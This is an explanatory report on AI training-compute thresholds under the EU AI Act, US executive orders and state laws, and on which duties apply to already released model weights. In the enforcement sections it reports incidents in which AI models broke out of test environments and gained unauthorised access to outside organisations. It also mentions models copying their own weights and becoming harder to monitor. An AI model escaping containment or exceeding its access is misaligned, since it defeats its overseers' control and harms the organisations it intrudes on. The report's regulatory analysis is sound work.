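# Training-compute thresholds and AI models that already exist: which duties follow the weights

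## Training runs, weights and the computation that laws count

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, used in training an artificial intelligence model, above which a law presumes the model to be powerful and imposes duties on someone. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both thresholds apply to a training run, which one company carries out once, over weeks or months. The run produces a computer file containing the model's weights, which other people may then copy, run and alter for years. The question is whether duties that begin with the run also apply to people who later hold the file.

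### What a training run makes

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training means feeding the network examples, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has the file containing them can run or change the model without anything more from the company that trained it.

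Pre-training is the large first run, in which a language model is trained on trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, to predict the next one. The model gets its general abilities from this run. Fine-tuning is any further training of existing weights, either on a narrower set of examples or by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, and the newly trained model has its own weights. Inference means running a finished model to get answers or actions. It uses the same chips and the same kind of arithmetic as training but doesn't change the weights.

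Pre-training has usually taken nearly all the computation, but its share is falling. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) puts fine-tuning at usually about 1% of the pre-training total, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a later study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on training after pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, attributes recent gains in ability increasingly to such later training and to extra computing power when models are used.

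### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that chips use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP over the whole run. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which performs 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week, it performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP. More than 50,000 A100s would have to run for a week to reach the EU threshold.

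An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out two ways to do the sum. The hardware method is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the chip's theoretical peak speed and U the fraction of that peak it achieves on average. U is always well below 1, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

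The rest of this report uses a hypothetical model M as its running example. M's developer used 5×10^25 FLOP to train it, which is above the EU threshold but below 10^26. The developer then published the weights for anyone to download, making M an open-weight model. If the developer had 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 FLOP per second (H × U), the cluster would perform 10^19 FLOP per second and the run would take 5×10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

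That chip speed is optimistic. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, has a peak of just under 10^15 FLOP per second, and the European Commission (2025) assumed 50% utilisation in its worked examples. At that rate, training M on 10,000 H100s would take about 117 days. The most similar real model is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is also open-weight and took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If all of them had run at 50% throughout, the formula would give about 56 days.

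The other method ignores the hardware and works from the model's design. For large language models of the common type,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic on each weight for each token: roughly two operations to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. If M has 400 billion weights, it must have read about 21 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues want regulators to ask for both calculations, since a wide gap between them would be a sign that something in the declaration is wrong.

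The European Commission accepts any method of counting that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. For M that means a figure between 3.5×10^25 and 6.5×10^25, and anything in that range leaves its legal position unchanged in both the EU and the US. The count is much rougher when a regulator or other outsider has to reconstruct it from the finished model. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, sometimes has only test scores to work from. When it checked that method against models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put the estimate for M over 10^26.

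### One large expense, then almost none

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate a run's cost by dividing its total FLOP by a chip's useful speed to get chip-hours, then multiplying by the hourly rent. They assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which puts the cost of M's run between about $60 million and about $280 million. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP would put it at $35 million, but they called their own rental price optimistic. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of euros, which fits better with Denain and Wu's estimate.

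A developer has to reserve chips, settle the design and gather data before a large training run, which makes the run convenient to regulate. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A competitor who already knows what works can avoid much of that spending.

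Downloading a copy of M involves no training operations. At two bytes per weight, the file is 800 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under two hours. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that open weights "cannot be recalled once released".

### Why lawmakers chose this number

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, but a rule meant to apply before those capabilities are known has to use something that can be measured earlier.

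Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the original full-length case that training compute is the best thing available. It rests on a chain. Experiments have found regularities, the scaling laws, by which more training compute goes with a lower loss, meaning a smaller error in the model's predictions. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater potential for harm, both because there is more to misuse and because more people come to rely on the model. Every link in this chain is loose, and they concluded that compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk". (How loose the link to ability has become is a subject for later.)

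Training compute is a loose measure but a practical one. A developer can calculate it from the planned design. Erben and colleagues estimate, from the limited information that companies publish, that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before pre-training starts that a model will cross the threshold. The number is also hard to manipulate, because cutting compute makes the model worse for a given design and training method, whereas a developer could hold down a score on a particular test without making the model much less able. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the usage without seeing the model or its data.

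Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and start-ups and covers companies that can afford a compliance department. This effect weakens as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a training run of fixed size costs a tenth as much after about seven years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold will reach smaller and smaller developers, which is one reason the European Commission must, according to its *General FAQ*, adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it.

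For these reasons, Heim and Koessler proposed using the threshold only as an "initial filter". Under their proposal, a company whose model crosses it would have to notify the regulator, test the model, and take a few precautions in the meantime, such as securing the weights. The tests would then determine which safeguards the model needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came to much the same view a year later, that training compute may serve as an easy first screen but should never be used alone.

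Heim and Koessler originally advised counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that so many people fine-tune the same model that measuring and reporting each version would be impractical. Yet the same paper cites estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20. These positions are consistent only because the advice concerns what is feasible to count. Heim and Koessler did not claim that later changes are harmless, and they wanted regulators to have enhanced versions of a model retested periodically. By 2025 Heim had co-written the study with Erben, which recommends counting all computation that directly updates the weights of the deployed model, including fine-tuning.

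### The four parts of a trigger

Heim and Koessler list five questions for anyone designing such a rule: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric picks those models out, what value of the metric to use, and what to require above it. It is a sensible list for a law about models that nobody has trained yet. None of the five asks which person owes the duty, or from what moment. When one company trains a model, sells access to it and keeps the file locked up, those answers are obvious. Once the weights are public they are most of the problem. For existing weights, meaning those of a model whose main training is over, it is more useful to take a trigger apart like this:

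1. What is counted. For M it is the 5×10^25 FLOP of the developer's run. Whether a stranger's later fine-tuning adds to that total, or starts a new one, depends on the law.
2. Who is bound. The plain case is the original developer, the company that trained the model first. Other candidates are a downstream modifier, who trains or alters the model further, and a host, who stores it for download or runs it for others.
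3. When the duty starts. It could be when the developer plans the run, when the count passes the line, or when the model reaches the public. Under the EU Act a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross.
4. What must be done. Some duties are single acts, such as sending a notification. Others, such as reporting serious incidents, last as long as people use the model, and they presuppose someone who can still find out what is happening to it.

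### What can happen to M

M's developer finished its run on day 58 and put the file online. From then on other people can do six things with it.

| What happens | Who does it | Are there new weights? | Training compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Anyone with enough storage | No | None |
| Hosting | A model library or cloud company | No | None |
| Running | A business or private user | No | None, only inference |
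| Further training | A downstream modifier | Yes, altered from M's | Often a small fraction of M's |
| Distillation | The developer of another model | Yes, a separate set | That of the new model's own run |
| More computing power per answer | Whoever runs M | No | None, but much more inference |

With more computing power per answer, M can reason at greater length, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. It may then solve problems that it failed when its developer tested it, although its weights and its training total of 5×10^25 operations have not changed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code for frontier AI, and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. Under a rule that counts training operations, copying, hosting or running M adds nothing to the total, however much hardware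 is used. Any duty owed at that point comes either from the original training run or from a different kind of rule.

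## How the EU AI Act's threshold binds the original developer

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do many kinds of task. Anyone who supplies such a model in the Union must document it, give companies that build products on it the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission, which enforces the chapter through its AI Office, normally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Suppliers have heavier duties for a smaller class, models with systemic risk, which a model usually enters because its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

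The hypothetical model M, trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, belongs to the class of models with systemic risk. Publishing its weights does not exempt its developer from the documentation duties, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source models does not cover such models.

### The number and the test behind it

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Because nobody can make that comparison for a model that doesn't exist yet, Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. Exceeding the threshold is only evidence, and the legal test is still the comparison with the best models of the day. The European Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve, but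 the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it.

The total generally includes all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", so reinforcement learning counts as well as pre-training. (The exceptions mostly concern distillation and synthetic data, covered in a later section.) Low-precision operations count the same as any others. The provider reports the total to two significant figures, so M's developer would write 5.0×10^25. The 30% margin for error matters only near the threshold. For example, a developer that reports 9×10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17×10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the margin.

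### Two weeks from knowing

Article 52(1) gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model crosses the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will". At 10^19 FLOP per second, M's run passed 10^25 FLOP on day 12 of 58. If the two weeks started then, the notice would be due on day 26, with the run almost half finished.

In practice the notification period starts earlier, because the European Commission expects companies to estimate the total before pre-training begins and to notify based on that estimate. If M's developer knew one to three weeks before the run, as Erben and colleagues think is typical, the deadline fell between a week before the run and a week into it. The notice contains the estimate and the method used to produce it, and the developer can keep training without waiting for approval. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still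 classify the model and fine the provider, whose duties then date from the moment the model met the condition.

A developer whose estimate comes out below the threshold has to keep counting compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. If a company trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, publishes it, and a year later uses another 2.5×10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05×10^25, and on the Commission's reading the company has to notify it. But Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to methods intended to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", so a company could argue that the count ends at release. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

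### Contesting the presumption

With its notice, the provider may argue that the model doesn't belong in the class despite its training compute. It would most obviously argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, perhaps because the training run went badly. The evidence would be test scores, or forecasts of them if training is still under way, and the European Commission advises adding details such as the number of weights and the training techniques. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the case would be difficult to make for M, which is at five times the threshold.

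A developer can't cite safeguards to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If it has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the Commission considers the refusals one way of managing a risk that is still there.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments against classification. If it rejects the arguments, the provider has owed the duties since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider hears the decision. They can apply again later, because the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may still classify the model on other grounds.

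The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. After a few years, dozens of newer models may have overtaken M, but the guidelines contain no procedure for its developer to ask to leave the class at that point. They provide for repeated review only where the Commission itself placed the model in the class by decision.

### Designation by decision

That decision, called designation, requires no minimum amount of training compute. Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the high-impact class. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts who, according to the European Commission, also advise the AI Office on classification. The criteria in Annex XIII include how autonomously a model can work and which tools it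 has access to.

The Commission can designate a model long after training, so designation is the part of Article 51 best suited to existing weights. The provider's extra duties start when it learns of the decision. After six months it may ask the Commission to reconsider, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons", and if the request fails it may ask again after another six months.

The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025 but has probably not done so. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026) covers the AI Office's first enforcement actions and the panel's planned work but mentions no designation. The panel has existed only since June 2026.

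### The four duties of Article 55

The European Commission sums up the extra duties in four headings. Each works differently once a developer has published the weights, as M's did.

| Duty | What the provider must do | How it applies to M |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and try to make it misbehave | As before, since the developer keeps its own copy |
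| Risk mitigation | Assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, marketing or using the model | Assessment works as before, but filters on the developer's servers protect nobody who uses another copy |
| Incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures | The developer may never hear of an incident on someone else's machine |
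| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse | There is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download, though the servers and unreleased versions still need protection |

A "serious incident" can be a cyberattack or the theft of weights. The European Commission also includes cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company.

Most providers of these models have signed the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which lists specific measures for meeting the duties. A provider that hasn't signed has to show in another way that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

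### One model from pre-training onwards

Under Recital 114, providers should take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". Developers keep retraining, compressing and merging models, so it is hard to tell where one model's lifecycle ends and another's begins. The European Commission defines the lifecycle broadly. It begins at the start of the large pre-training run and includes anything that the provider, or someone acting on the provider's behalf, does to the model afterwards, whether before or after release.

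If M's developer spends another 5×10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning a year after release and publishes the result under a new name, the result still counts as the same model, now at 5.5×10^25 FLOP. The developer must update the documentation and reassess the risks. The Commission wants continuous assessment, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". But because M had already crossed the threshold, the improved version apparently needs no new notice. A developer could make M much more capable in this way, and the Commission would learn of it only through the continuing duties, if at all.

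The Commission's definition of a model's life covers its development, market availability and use, and gives a starting point but no end point. People may use copies of M for decades. Read literally, the definition would require the developer to assess risks for all that time, although the Commission also says that the measures should be proportionate. The duties cover only what the provider does or commissions. If someone unconnected to the provider trains M further, the Commission applies a different test, the one-third criterion.

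### When marketing starts the duties, and when it delays them

A provider, under Article 3, is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing on the market means supplying the model in the Union for the first time as part of a business, even if nobody pays for it. It makes no difference where the company is based, though one outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission lists ways in which a company can do this, and most are what one would expect, such as a download, a cloud service or a chatbot. The last item on its list is internal use of certain kinds. Applied to M, the rules come out roughly like this:

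| What M's developer does | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| Offers the weights for download in the Union in June 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Offers them for download in September 2025 | At once |
| Keeps the weights and sells access through a chatbot from September 2025 | At once |
| Runs M only in-house from September 2025, to deliver a service to customers in the Union | At once, if M is essential to the service |
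| Runs M only in-house from September 2025, to decide on applications from people in the Union | At once, if the decisions affect their rights |
| Uses M only for research on its next model | Probably never |

Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market on 2 August 2025 into compliance. This covers Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was released in 2024 and is well over the threshold. The Commission applies the later date to such a model throughout its life, so if Meta improved the same weights in 2026, the improved version would also have until 2027. An equally capable new model would not get the extra time. Providers don't have to retrain old models or make them unlearn data where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify not doing so.

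The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the 2 August 2027 date for older general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the only postponements listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). *EU AI Act News* (2026), which the law firm Mayer Brown wrote just after the Omnibus took effect, still gives the August 2027 date for older models.

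Companies that had trained a model by August 2025 but not yet marketed it got no such grace period. If the model was over the threshold and they planned to market it, the Commission expected to be notified within two weeks of 2 August 2025. The Commission promised particular consideration to companies marketing their first model with systemic risk.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company becomes a provider by marketing a model, yet it must notify the Commission before training the model. The European Commission deals with this by applying the duty to companies that train a model "with a view to placing it on the market". That wording does not describe a company that means to keep its model to itself. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

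The Commission narrows the gap by counting a model as on the market if a company uses it in-house for work that is "essential" to a product or service it supplies to others, or that affects people's rights in the Union. The guidelines give no example of "essential" work, and it could be argued either way whether an unreleased model that writes the code for a company's chatbot is essential to the chatbot. The clearest gap is in the last row of the table, where a company uses a powerful model only to help design its successor. The Act will cover the successor when the company sells it, but may never have covered the model that helped to build it.

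This question became practical in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model under test had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests at all. Lawyers doubted that it does because of the research exemption, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans argued the opposite, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

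If a company was testing a new version of a model that it already sold, the lifecycle rule supports the Commission's position, because the model has a provider, and that provider must assess risks that arise from development as well as from use. If the model came from a new pre-training run and nobody outside the company had ever had access to it, the exemption seems to apply as written. If the company later released that model, the Commission would have to decide whether the duties had applied during the tests, because it counts a model's life from the start of pre-training, and the guidelines don't resolve that question.

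### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure, including how providers must give access to a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces that regulation.

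The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can comply by switching it off. M's developer could take down its download page, but that would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

So far the AI Office has used the mildest of these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice", with formal measures to follow if talks are not enough. The Commission took its first formal step in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the first requests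 had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin. It asked the two companies for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The scientific panel contributed questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only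 sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, Stanciuc reported.

Effective enforcement also depends on what the Commission can check. The provider estimates its own compute, runs its own tests and decides whether an internal use is essential. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. The Commission has opened a whistleblower channel, which may reveal undeclared training runs.

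The European Commission is also considering embedded evaluators, independent experts who would work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as its staff. Its *Call for participants*, for a workshop in January 2027, asks what access would be appropriate and gives internal-only models as an example. Such access would let an outsider see a model before its release, but the workshop is only collecting expert opinion and gives evaluators no right of access.

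## How US thresholds bind the original developer

No act of Congress attaches duties to training compute. President Biden imposed some by executive order in October 2023, but President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The order and the state laws all set the general threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, so they do not cover the hypothetical model M, at 5×10^25, or Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8×10^25. Much of what follows assumes that M's developer later trains a larger model, M2, with 2×10^26 operations.

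### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI companies, but did not address the companies directly. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for the national defence.

The duty to report fell on any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this class mainly by ability. It covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of weights, worked in many contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model still counted if it had safeguards that kept users from these abilities. The European Commission treats refusals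 the same way.

Like the EU Act, the order backed its definition with numbers, to hold until the Secretary set better ones:

- for a model, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training;
- for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, more than 10^23;
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with all the machines in one data centre and links between them faster than 100 gigabits per second.

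The order counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a company could not avoid the threshold by training partly in integer arithmetic. The EU Act counts only floating-point operations. The order's biological threshold, 10^23 operations, is a thousand times lower than its general one. At the prices behind Denain and Wu's estimates, a run of that size would cost roughly $120,000 to $560,000, which a well-funded university laboratory can afford, so this threshold was the part of the order most likely to reach beyond the big companies.

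The cluster rule applied to individuals as well as companies, and it covered hardware regardless of how the owner used it. A cluster at the threshold could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at its theoretical peak, and building one would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. M's developer, with 10,000 chips, would have had no cluster to report.

Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" to the government about planned and current training runs, the security around them, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. This duty did not limit what they could build or release.

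The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order itself put no duty on cloud companies. Until the Secretary chose a better test, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster of the size just described. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to give the same information to the US companies. The reports would have covered only training runs, so they would not have included a foreign customer who rented the same chips to run a finished model.

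### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security first gathered the information with a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024). The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters at the time.

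The proposed rule would have required any American person or company, including foreign branches and anyone located in the United States, to email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out an "applicable activity" or planned to within six months. The applicable activities were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second. The bureau would then have sent questions, and recipients would have had 30 days to answer. Biological models were to have a separate survey. For clusters, the bureau tripled the networking-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre.

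The proposed rule defined training broadly, as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power". This included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer the training. But the threshold applied to a single run. If M's developer put the finished model through a further 6×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1×10^26, above the threshold, though neither run would exceed it alone. The order covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests adding the two runs together. The proposed rule covered "any AI model training run" above that amount, which suggests counting them separately, and it had no provision for combining stages.

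The duty would also have expired in less than two years without new activity. If M2's training run had ended in March 2025, its developer would have notified the bureau by 15 April. If it then trained nothing else that large and bought no large cluster, it would have sent seven quarterly emails affirming that it had nothing to report, the last in January 2027. In its commentary, the bureau went somewhat further than the rule's text and said it expected companies to report changes to earlier answers during those quarters. After that, the developer would have owed nothing, however many people were using M2, until it trained another model that large or bought a large cluster.

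Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) before the department had made the rule final, and no final version seems to have followed. The Defense Production Act still lets the president demand this kind of information by regulation or subpoena, so a later administration could probably bring the reports back without asking Congress.

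### A classified test in place of a number

Trump issued his own order on powerful models on 2 June 2026. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) specifies no amount of compute. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking AI models on hacking and related work, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify.

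Under a voluntary framework, a company can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government can choose together. Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

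This is a capability trigger, a rule that applies because of what a model can do, and it avoids some of the problems with counting operations. M is far below 10^26, but the director could designate it if it were good enough at finding software flaws. However, a developer can't learn whether the rule applies until the government has run a secret test on a working model, although it can work out training compute from a design document. A model that was very good at biology but poor at hacking would presumably not qualify. The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers may decline to take part, the agencies may draw the criteria narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

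The order also provides no penalty for staying out of the framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client note from the law firm Skadden, expect softer pressure. They think companies that stay out may do worse in winning government contracts or getting early access to other firms' models, and that the framework could become the basis for firmer oversight.

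The order does little about existing weights, because the offer of access comes before release and the framework has no step for a model that is already out. With an open-weight model, a bad result could change anything only during those 30 days, because afterwards other people hold copies. The administration can still stop a company that keeps its weights, and it doesn't rely only on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. An instruction like that would do nothing about copies of M, and neither would the European Commission's power of recall.

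### One definition in three states

The rules that now bind American developers are state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties do not apply until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

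The three have nearly the same core. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a common template for state regulation. A "frontier model" is a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". (What that phrase means for someone who fine-tunes another company's model is a question for a later section.)

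So the state count is cumulative, which settles the case that the Commerce proposal left open. If M's developer adds 6×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to M, the improved model is a frontier model at 1.1×10^26, and its developer comes under the state laws for the first time, perhaps years after it first published M. The original M is a separate file with a smaller total and stays outside the laws. None of the three laws gives a margin for error like the European Commission's 30%, or a method for calculating the total, so a company whose own records put a model at 9.5×10^25 has to decide for itself how sure it is of that figure.

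Under the EU Act, a company becomes responsible as a provider by marketing a model, whereas in California and New York a "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute. M2's developer therefore gains that status when the training run begins and keeps it even if it never gives anyone outside the company access to M2. The gap in the EU rules for a model used only to help design its successor doesn't arise in the same way under these state laws.

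The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* drops the past tense, defining a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. Read very literally, the definition would no longer cover a company once its last large run had finished. A court is unlikely to read it that way, since the same law requires reports about modified versions of existing models and filings from companies that merely operate one. The wording still matters because the statute's coverage depends on the training run.

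Becoming a frontier developer triggers few immediate duties. No state requires a company to report that it is starting a training run above 10^26 operations or that it has crossed that threshold. Under the EU Act, by contrast, the Commission should have M2's estimated compute around the time pre-training starts. California would first learn of M2 from the report published at release, unless it received an incident report or a risk assessment of internal use sooner.

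### What changes at $500 million

All three states place more demanding duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each release, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

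The most important of these duties is to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

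The framework must describe how the company uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights, and manages risks from using its models internally. The company must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. Normally every three months, large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

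Revenue is an odd measure of danger. Doubling the earlier estimates for M puts the cost of a run of 10^26 operations between $120 million and $560 million. A start-up with rich investors and no products could pay that and, lacking revenue, would owe no framework or risk summaries. It would still have to publish the short report and give notice of incidents, but the civil penalties in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers. A small developer that ignored these duties would therefore break the law without facing any obvious fine.

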